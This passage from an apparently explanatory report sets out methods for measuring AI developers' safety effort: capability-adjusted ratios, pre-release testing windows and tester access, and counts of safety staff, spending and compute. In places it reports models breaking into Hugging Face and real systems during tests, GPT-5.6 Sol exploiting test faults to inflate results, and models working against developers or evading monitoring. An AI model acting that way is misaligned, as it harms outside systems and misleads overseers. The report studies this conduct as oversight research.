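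Dividing by the logarithm of the horizon, which counts doublings, to make the numbers less extreme gives a result that depends on the unit of time. In minutes, the base-2 logarithm rises from 5.9 to 9.5, and Alder's ratio rises by about a quarter. In seconds, the ratio rises by about half. In hours, the first logarithm is zero, so the first ratio is undefined.

### Why dividing by a capability index is invalid

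The same problem rules out dividing by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used score of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Lewis sets out the equation behind it:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. C and D affect the score only through their difference. If Epoch added 100 to the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark, the equation would predict the same scores. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies.

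Epoch AI uses a convenient scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and states that the absolute values are meaningless by themselves. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

Suppose Alder's best model goes from 130 to 150 while its safety staff grow from 50 to 100. Staff per index point rise 73%, from 0.38 to 0.67. Subtracting 120 from every score changes nothing about the models, but the scores become 10 and 30, and staff per point fall by a third, from 5 to 3.3. Neither answer is more correct, because the index, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero.

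Differences between index scores do not have this problem, because moving the zero leaves them unchanged, so an analyst can compare how fast the index rises in two periods. METR did this with Anthropic's own version of the index and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index scores of Alder's models had sped up by the same factor while its safety staff doubled, safety staff time per point gained would have risen by about 5%. It would have risen by about 33% at the low end of the confidence interval and fallen by about 29% at the high end.

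This is far from the 83% fall found by dividing by the time horizon. The two measures differ because equal point gains on the index correspond to repeated doublings of the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same apart from the vertical axis.

He also doubts that equal gains on the index represent equal gains in capability, since that assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so it may not extend to other abilities. Comparing rates is arithmetically valid but gives weak evidence about dangers outside those fields.

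### Comparing safeguards with what the risk requires

An analyst can also account for capability by listing the safeguards that the current risk requires and checking whether the developer has them, instead of calculating a ratio. This approach became more important in 2025, when the leading developers changed their main argument for why their models were safe.

Until about May 2025, developers said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how four of them began to say instead that safeguards contain those abilities. Anthropic made this change with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that it needed safeguards. By August, all four said that their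 best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons.

A developer that makes this admission has to stop extremists from getting dangerous answers from the model and from stealing its weights, because a thief can easily switch off the safeguards. The post found decent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that their filters on dangerous answers were robust. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its filters, and the post called xAI's claims dubious.

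Counting safeguards would make this change look like a clear improvement, because the developers added new protections. But the models had also become more dangerous, and safety now depended on whether those protections worked. The comparison with earlier models is also uncertain, because the post's author had already argued that the developers' tests did not support their claims that those models lacked dangerous capabilities. Protections may have been inadequate well before developers acknowledged the danger.

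Once a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous, further tests of whether it is dangerous add little, and tests of the safeguards matter more. If the developer then spends fewer days testing whether the model is dangerous, that alone would not mean that the standard had fallen.

Absolute and capability-relative measures can give different results for security against theft. The post uses a scale of security levels on which SL5 can keep out states. It says SL3 is appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and spread them. Google DeepMind reported SL2, one level short. For AI that greatly speeds up AI research, the post calls for SL5. If a developer rose from SL2 to SL3 while its models became that capable, its security would improve by one level but its shortfall would grow from one level to two.

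This approach is weak because someone has to decide what the risk requires, and a developer can close the gap by lowering its own requirements. Anthropic's security standard excluded many insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. According to the post, Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it could not meet the earlier version.

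Three of the four developers also reserved the right to require less if rivals did. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to say publicly that it was doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case it would add little to the risk. If an analyst accepted this reasoning when setting the requirement, the requirement would fall along with rivals' standards, and the analyst could not detect a race to the bottom.

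It can also be unclear whether a requirement has come into force. Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. METR's estimate in November was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well above and below it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

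An analyst should therefore write down the requirement for each level of danger at the baseline, and judge later models by it. If the developer or outside experts later revise the requirement, the analyst can show the result under both versions.

### Whether the effort needed grows with capability

Dividing by the time horizon treats a model with a horizon twelve times as long as needing twelve times as much safety work, but developers can reuse some of this work. The AI Lab Watch post predicts that as models improve, developers will keep relying on the same basic method of filtering out dangerous answers. METR can also run the same tasks on successive models, and each evaluation typically takes it one or two weeks or a little longer.

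But reusable work eventually has to be extended as models become more capable. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has had to build harder ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that just having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For 1-hour tasks, this would take 100 hours. METR's method for assessing GPT-5 also included automated review of the model's reasoning and a checklist of questions for OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that METR expects extending this method to more capable models to require considerable work.

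The objection is therefore partly right, and whether Alder's staffing kept up depends on how much of its safety work grows with the time horizon. Suppose 50 safety staff were enough in February 2025, and that some of their work was reusable while the rest grew in proportion to the horizon. If 2 of the 50 did work that grows, Alder would need 48 + 2 × 12 = 72 people a year later, and its 100 would be more than enough. If 10 did, it would need 40 + 10 × 12 = 160. Its 100 staff would be just enough if about 4.5 of the original 50, or 9%, did work that grows. With the 7-hour horizon from METR's private tasks, that share would be about 16%.

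The number of staff needed could also grow by a fixed amount each time the horizon doubles, instead of in proportion to the horizon. Going from 1 hour to 12 takes about 3.6 doublings, so Alder's 50 extra people would be enough if each doubling required no more than about 14 new staff.

The amount of work one person can do may also change. In informal polls and interviews by METR, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. These estimates are guesses, and they do not measure how much safety research sped up. If safety staff gained even a fraction of that, a headcount would understate the growth in their work.

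No developer has published what share of its safety work grows with capability. An analyst who reports safety staff per hour of time horizon should therefore also report the total number of safety staff, and state how large that share would have to be for the staff to be too few.

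## Measuring how long and how freely models are tested before release

Testing time is a process indicator, meaning it measures what a developer does for safety, not how safe the resulting model is. A newspaper reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but allowed only days for its later models. Checking a claim like this requires knowing what counts as the start and end of testing, who tested the model, which version they tested, and what the developer let them do with it.

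### Which days count

Hazel, an invented developer, gives an outside tester an early version of its new model on 1 March. Hazel's staff start using the model across the company on 10 March. On 20 March the tester receives the launch candidate, the version Hazel plans to release. Managers approve the release on 27 March, and the public gets the model on 30 March.

The testing period lasted 29 days if counted from the early version to the release, or 10 days if counted from the launch candidate. The period from the launch candidate to the managers' decision was 7 days. Broad use inside the company began after only 9 days of testing, all on the early version.

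The 7-day figure is the strictest. Tests that finish after the release decision cannot change it, and tests on an early version can miss what later training adds. Developers rarely publish all five dates, so an analyst should record whichever are available and compare only windows that start and end at the same points. The number of testers also matters, since nine people working for 10 days do more work than two people working for 30.

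The record should include internal use because a model can do damage before its public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's review of nine AI companies, includes a survey that five of them answered. One company said its outside tests finished before broad internal use of the model, and another said they finished after.

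### The version, the tester and the access

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the outsiders test checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, reported on a version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to work around these faults, and warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one, so the tests could not show how well the full set worked.

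The released model can differ only slightly from the version tested. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, which it did not mention in the model card's summary. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they released the last version they tested. OpenAI's answer is unknown because the published survey prints Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column as well, apparently by mistake.

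The record should also show whether testers are the developer's own staff, paid or unpaid outsiders, or government employees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside testers payment or free use of its models, and never makes this depend on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

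For technical access, the survey's five answer options make a convenient scale:

1. Testers use the model as a customer would, with the usual filters on.
2. The developer switches the filters off.
3. Testers get a model without safety training, which will answer even harmful requests.
4. Testers can train the model further.
5. Testers can read and change its internal workings.

OpenAI and Meta reported that the highest access they had allowed testers was level 3, and Google DeepMind reported level 2. All three limited the number of queries, though the limits were higher than those for customers. A tester with only level 1 access may measure the filters instead of what the model can do, however long the test lasts.

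Testers may also be unable to publish what they find. OpenAI's contract terms treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential and require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An analyst who sees only published reports cannot tell whether a developer has blocked others.

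### A coding sheet

The sheet below has one entry for each tester of each model. The last column uses METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, as described in OpenAI's system card for those models.

| Field | What to record | Example: METR on o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Date and exact version | April 2025 |
| Tester | Staff, paid outsider, unpaid outsider or government | Unpaid outsider |
| Early access | First day with any version | Not stated |
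| Launch candidate | First day with the version planned for release | Not stated |
| Decision | Last day on which results could change the release | Not stated |
| Internal use | First day of broad use inside the company | Not stated |
| Length of work | Days, and number of people | 15 days; people not stated |
| Version tested | Early, launch candidate or released | Earlier checkpoints |
| Technical access | Level 1 to 5, and whether testers could read the model's reasoning | Not stated |
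| Query limit | None, above customer level, customer level or below | Not stated |
| Other information | Internal results, incidents, training details | Some internal test results, with explanations |
| Publication | Free, after approval, developer's summary or none | METR's report and OpenAI's summary |

The card has information for six of the twelve rows but none of the four dates needed to calculate a window. The "15 days" is how long METR's work lasted, and METR may have had access for longer.

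Missing values need two codes: "not stated" if someone has read the document and found no value, and "not checked" if nobody has looked yet. Recording unchecked values as "not stated" would make developers seem more secretive than they are. Vague answers should be recorded as ranges rather than single numbers.

### What testers reported in 2025 and 2026

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. GPT-4 had received six months of testing. Testers had days to test newer models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

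Some of the complaints were about how models were tested, which a count of days would not measure. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. These tests can involve fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected data, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had reportedly fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing.

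OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests.

The report is good evidence that several people had much less time than testers of GPT-4, but weaker evidence of how large the fall was. The six-month figure seems to cover all the testing of one model, while the later figures cover the time given to particular testers. METR worked for 15 days on o3 and o4-mini, which were released days after the article, so at least one outside group had more than a week with the models in question.

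In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap stopped them from running large evaluations in the time available. With a low cap, testers cannot make up for lost days by running more tests at once.

Axios did not report how many testers had this experience or which companies were involved. Its account also does not fit well with the earlier one, in which OpenAI's testers already had only days. The two may describe different testers or companies, or testing periods may have lengthened in between. Together, they do not establish a steady decline from months to weeks to days.

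Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to keep good relations with the companies because the companies choose whether to give them access. A tester's failure to complain is therefore poor evidence that it had enough time.

### The windows on record

The table combines figures from the Financial Times' sources, system cards, testers' reports and the company survey. "None found" means the source describes the testing, but we found no figure for how long it lasted.

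| Model and year | Tester | Length | Version and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI and others | 6 months (anonymous sources) | None found |
| GPT-4 (2023) | METR | Not checked | Not checked |
| o1 (2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Unfinished version without all safeguards |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Not checked | Not checked |
| o3 (2025) | Testers cited by the Financial Times | Days (anonymous sources) | Checkpoints |
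| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | None found | Early versions and launch candidates |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | None found | Early versions and launch candidates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Apollo Research | None found | Relevant filters off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | None found | Final version, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning |
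| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | Not checked | Not checked |

Apollo Research is an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The British government body that tested o1 later changed its name to the UK AI Security Institute.

In the survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was more than two weeks. The next option was more than three weeks, so their answer means roughly 15 to 21 days. This doesn't suggest a fall from METR's 15 days in 2025, but a company's longest window can stay the same while its typical one shrinks. The table cannot establish a trend in testing time because it has so few figures and the only long one comes from anonymous sources.

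There is slightly more evidence on access, and some of it suggests that OpenAI now lets outside testers see more than it used to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, for GPT-5.5, the UK institute also received prototype safeguards and the design of the system that monitors the model. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, though it is unclear from OpenAI's system card whether METR could read their reasoning.

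Four of the five companies that answered the survey had commissioned outside tests before release. Meta named eight testers. Anthropic listed only the UK institute, for cybersecurity, and referred readers to its system cards for more. Z.ai had commissioned none. The other four companies in the index, including xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer. Averaging the answers would probably overstate how common outside testing is, because companies with little to report have less reason to reply.

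The dates of testers' reports cannot reliably fill the gaps. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, and METR lists its report on that model under 30 October. METR may have published late or tested the model after release, so the dates do not show how long it had before release.

### One long test against twelve short ones

Suppose Hazel releases one model in its first year, after 180 days of testing, and twelve in its second year, each after 10 days of testing. Testing time per release falls by 94%, from 180 days to 10, while total testing time per year falls by 33%, from 180 days to 120.

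Which figure matters more depends on whether dangers carry over from one release to the next. If testers have a 2% chance each day of finding a particular dangerous flaw, their chance of finding it within n days is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 97% for the 180-day test and 18% for a 10-day test.

If all twelve models have the same flaw, the twelve tests together have a 91% chance of finding it, almost as good as the single long test. But Hazel still has an 82% chance of releasing the first model without noticing the flaw. If each model instead has a new flaw, testers will find only about two of the twelve before release. Time per year is therefore a reasonable measure for flaws that Hazel can safely fix later. Time per release is a better measure for dangers that a single release could create, such as help with a biological weapon.

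Some tests also cannot fit into a short window. If Hazel wanted to watch volunteers use the model for 60 days, it could do so in the first year but not before any of the twelve later releases.

### Finding out why a window shrank

The clearest sign of rushed testing is an unfinished planned test. When US AISI and UK AISI tested o1, they first tried their tests on a set of practice tasks and fixed the problems. They then ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it again. They wrote that more time and resources could have led to clearer conclusions. With even less time, testers might have to skip the second run and leave faults in a test, which can make a dangerous model look weak. Testers could make such cuts visible by writing a test plan before access begins and recording what they completed, shortened or dropped.

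Automation could shorten testing without lowering its quality, as OpenAI argued in 2025. It can also add checks. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a check that used past user conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often the new model would behave unsafely in ordinary use. To show that automation explains a shorter testing period, a developer could run the old and new methods on the same model and publish both sets of results, along with the number of attempts and the hours of human review.

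Human review still matters because models increasingly cheat on tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. An automated test that missed the cheating would have finished sooner but produced a misleading result.

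A smaller update may also need less testing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked whether the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already assessed. METR concluded that it was, and measured a rise in time horizon of about 18%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had not encouraged the model to hide its reasoning, and did not verify these independently.

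However, twelve successive increases of 18% would raise the time horizon about sevenfold, even though each might justify only a brief test. The record should therefore compare each model with the last one that received a full evaluation, as well as with its immediate predecessor. It should also note how long an evaluation's conclusions are meant to hold. METR limited its conclusion to the next six months and assumed no sudden jump in capability.

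Finally, testers may have moved their work away from the period just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that harm no longer depends mainly on public release, because a model working against its developer could already cause harm during training. For this reason, some evaluators quoted by Axios want outsiders to test models during training. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional tests before release do not provide.

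METR's work seems to have shifted in this direction. Its list of evaluations done with developers has six entries for 2025 and two for 2026, the latest in September. In 2026 it also ran two longer risk assessments, from February to March and from August to October. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer pilot project. The coding sheet would show no METR testing of GPT-5.5, although METR and OpenAI were working together more broadly than before.

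A dated log of every outside test, including tests during training, would show whether the days cut from pre-release testing had been shifted into training or dropped. For each test, the log would need to list the version tested and the decision that the results could still affect. Testing during training can replace testing before release only if someone also checks what changed between the last tested version and the released one.

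## Counting safety staff, spending and computing power

How well a developer can test and protect its models depends partly on how many people work on safety and how much money and computing power they have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not regularly publish any of these figures. Outsiders have to estimate them from scattered evidence, and their estimates depend heavily on which jobs they count as safety work.

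### How the definition can decide the answer

An invented company, Rowan, employs 40 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A year later it has 30. Over the same year, the total number of staff it labels as safety, including security engineers and content moderators, rises from 100 to 300.

| Who counts as safety staff | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
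|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 40 | 30 | falls by 25% |
| Also testers of dangerous abilities | 50 | 50 | none |
| Also security engineers | 70 | 150 | rises by 114% |
| Also content moderators | 100 | 300 | triples |

All four rows are accurate, but they measure different things. Security engineers protect the model's weights from theft, and moderators mostly deal with misuse of current products. Neither group does much to find out whether a more capable model will obey its developer. The fall in the top row may not mean that Rowan has cut anything, since ten alignment researchers could have become testers. An analyst should therefore count each group separately, keep the baseline year's definitions, and report a narrow and a broad total before calculating any ratios.

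Labels make safety staff hard to count at real companies too. In April 2026, the New Yorker asked OpenAI for interviews with researchers working on existential safety, the effort to prevent AI from destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Yet in the Future of Life Institute's survey, published that July, OpenAI listed teams and projects on alignment, on overseeing and controlling models, and on preventing them from scheming. Someone searching for "existential safety" might therefore find nobody and miss several groups that a search for "alignment" would find.

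### Where staff numbers come from

Company team pages are the easiest place to start, and archived copies let an analyst compare the pages over time. But a company chooses which teams to name, rarely lists every member, and may leave a page unchanged long after a reorganisation.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, give dates for each job, so an analyst can reconstruct staffing in earlier years. But many AI researchers have a general title such as "member of technical staff", and some have no profile. If a company keeps 100 safety staff while the share who can be identified from their profiles rises from 60% to 80%, the count rises from 60 to 80. People also update their profiles late, which makes the count for the most recent months unreliable. Repeating the count a year later shows how much late updates change it.

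A survey can avoid these problems by asking every company the same question. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time-equivalent technical staff they had on each team focused mainly on technical safety research. It told them to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. The published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind, and xAI did not take part. The institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which is a reason for concern but does not establish that xAI had no safety staff.

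Even a complete list of safety teams would miss safety work that other teams do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals will need large efforts from people in many departments across the company. A product engineer who spends a fifth of her time building a filter against dangerous requests would not appear in a count of safety teams. If 200 engineers did the same, the count would miss the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. Counting all 200 as safety staff would overstate the work, so the best unit is time spent on safety.

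A headcount also leaves out safety work done by AI. Anthropic has tested using Claude to devise ways to correct alignment failures, though the failures it studied were narrower than those in real products.

### What the spending figures cover

Tax filings are more reliable than job titles, but they describe a legal entity, not a type of work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its filings list expenses of $51 million for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). This 94% drop came as OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019 and the nonprofit scaled back its own activities, so it doesn't measure a change in OpenAI's overall effort. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the article, warns that the forms are poorly suited to capturing what OpenAI does.

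Grants are easier to see than internal budgets. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million for all purposes. In March 2026 its successor, the OpenAI Foundation, pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, but that money also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children's mental health. The foundation had earlier committed $25 billion to similar causes without setting a time frame. Adding the two pledges could count the same money twice, because the $1 billion may be part of the $25 billion.

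In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project, an alignment research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). The money pays for research outside OpenAI, so the figure doesn't show how much the company spends on its own safety staff or whether that amount has changed.

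### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

Computing power, or compute, is often the scarcest resource in AI research because experiments on large models need many specialised chips. The most specific promise that any of these companies has made about resources is also about compute.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The New Yorker later wrote that this computing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion, which is over 130 times OpenAI's 2026 grant to The Alignment Project.

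The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, and did not return to work after staff pressure brought Altman back. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

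A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

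A 2026 New Yorker report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, cites four people who worked on or closely with the team and put its share of OpenAI's compute at between 1% and 2%. One researcher said that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

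These accounts are strong evidence that the team got much less than it expected. Most of the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both publications, but Leike made his complaint publicly. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the exact promise, because the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most in the last year.

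Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough compute for 100 units of work a year, and that the team used 1.5 units in its first year.

| Reading of the promise | Due in year 1 | Due over four years | Share of the year 1 amount delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units | 7.5% |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units | 30% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 unit | 20 units | 150% |

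Depending on the reading, 1.5 units could be a large breach or more than enough. The reported 1% to 2% is also a share of the company's total compute, which may have grown after July 2023. If that total had doubled, 1.5% of it would be 3 units, still short of the 5 due under the middle reading.

The words "secured to date" matter even more in later years. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would use 4,000 units over four years. Giving alignment 20 units, or 0.5% of that total, would fulfil the two weaker readings. Even the strictest reading would require only 2%.

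OpenAI later described the promise differently. On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked in a letter whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered that it would keep allocating 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, so it did not have to give the actual percentage (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

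The original announcement partly supports this broader reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the compute was for controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting that existing work would make the promise much easier to keep, just as counting moderators turned Rowan's fall into a rise. Altman's version also left out "secured to date". If he meant 20% of all current compute, the promise would be harder to keep.

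To let outsiders check the promise, OpenAI would have had to publish how much computing power it had in July 2023, how much it would release each year and which projects counted. It would also have needed to measure computing power in a unit that reflects the quality of the chips. If half of a company's chips are new and do three times as much work as the old ones, a team with 2% of all the chips, all of them old, has only 1% of the company's computing power.

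An outside auditor could check these figures without making them all public. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations deep access to its internal systems. The tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* include studying models during training and checking whether safeguards would catch a model working against its developer, but not measuring the share of compute that goes to safety. The original four-year period ends in July 2027, so an audit could still establish how much compute OpenAI has provided under each reading.

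A newer figure of 20% could cause further confusion. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models for misbehaviour could add about 20% to the compute needed to run them. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says that AI companies now devote 20% of their resources to alignment, although the article explains that this is not what OpenAI meant. If the monitored work took up 10% of a company's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the total. The monitoring is still a real increase in safety work, and OpenAI has made it mandatory for some training and testing.

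### Departures, reorganisations and temporary moves

The Superalignment team's history also shows how a headcount can mislead. A count of the team's members would rise from zero in July 2023 and return to zero in May 2024. Both changes would be misleading, because most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, as Leike said at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and OpenAI later planned to fold the team's work into its wider research, as Goldman (2024) noted, citing Bloomberg.

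The reorganisation may still have done harm. The team lost both leaders, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win it more compute. An analyst could check what each of the 25 people was working on six months later. If most had moved to ordinary product work, the reorganisation would have been a cut to alignment work. Without that information, an analyst can record that the team ended but can't measure any fall in alignment work.

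Departures are easier to count than new hires, because people often announce them and they attract far more attention. Fortune (2024) listed eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. If a group of 50 loses 15 people and hires 20, it grows to 55, but news coverage may show only the losses. The group may still have become weaker if the people who left were its most experienced. Someone who moves to another developer's safety team lowers one company's count without changing the industry's total.

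Temporary moves can raise the count of safety staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

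This was a substantial shift towards protection, although many definitions of AI safety would exclude reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic disclosed the move on 31 August 2026, a month after reporting that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as still under way. An analyst who used the announcement date would wrongly treat the move as a response to the July disclosures.

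An annual staff count taken in January would miss the move of 150 engineers, and one taken in May could make it look like a permanent gain. Recording time worked would avoid both errors. If each engineer spent three months on the work, the total would be 37.5 person-years.

### Counting safety papers and their authors

Analysts can partly check what companies say about their staff against published research. They can search for each company's papers on a fixed list of topics, such as alignment and the detection of dangerous abilities, and count the papers and their distinct authors.

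A count of safety research should include company blogs, because a search of formal papers could miss some of the work published there. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries research on subjects such as finding flaws in a model's character and making tests of coding models more realistic. But posts vary in length, and one project can produce both a post and a paper, so counting projects is better than counting documents. Using author lists to count staff also requires care, because the lists can include outside collaborators and omit team members. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement named three people, followed by "others from the Superalignment team".

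A count of a company's safety publications depends on both how much research it does and how much it is willing to reveal. Suppose a company completes 30 safety projects in one year and publishes 80% of them, then completes 50 the next year and publishes 40%. Its published projects fall from 24 to 20, although its research has grown by two-thirds. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a safeguard may help someone get around it. They may also want to hide embarrassing results or keep useful methods from competitors.

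When a company publishes less safety research, comparing the drop with the change in its other publications gives a rough check on whether it cut the research or became more secretive. If both fall by about the same proportion, greater secrecy is a likely explanation. If only safety publications fall, a cut in safety research becomes more plausible, although the company may have become more secretive about safety.

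Papers also come out after the work is done, and they reveal little about the conditions in which researchers worked. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Kahn's source said that a lack of compute was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas. A count of papers would include this one but would not reflect the experiments that the team could not run.

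### The figures available from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the most specific figures for the five companies. "None found" means that there was no figure in company statements, news reports or the survey.

| Company | Staff | Spending | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
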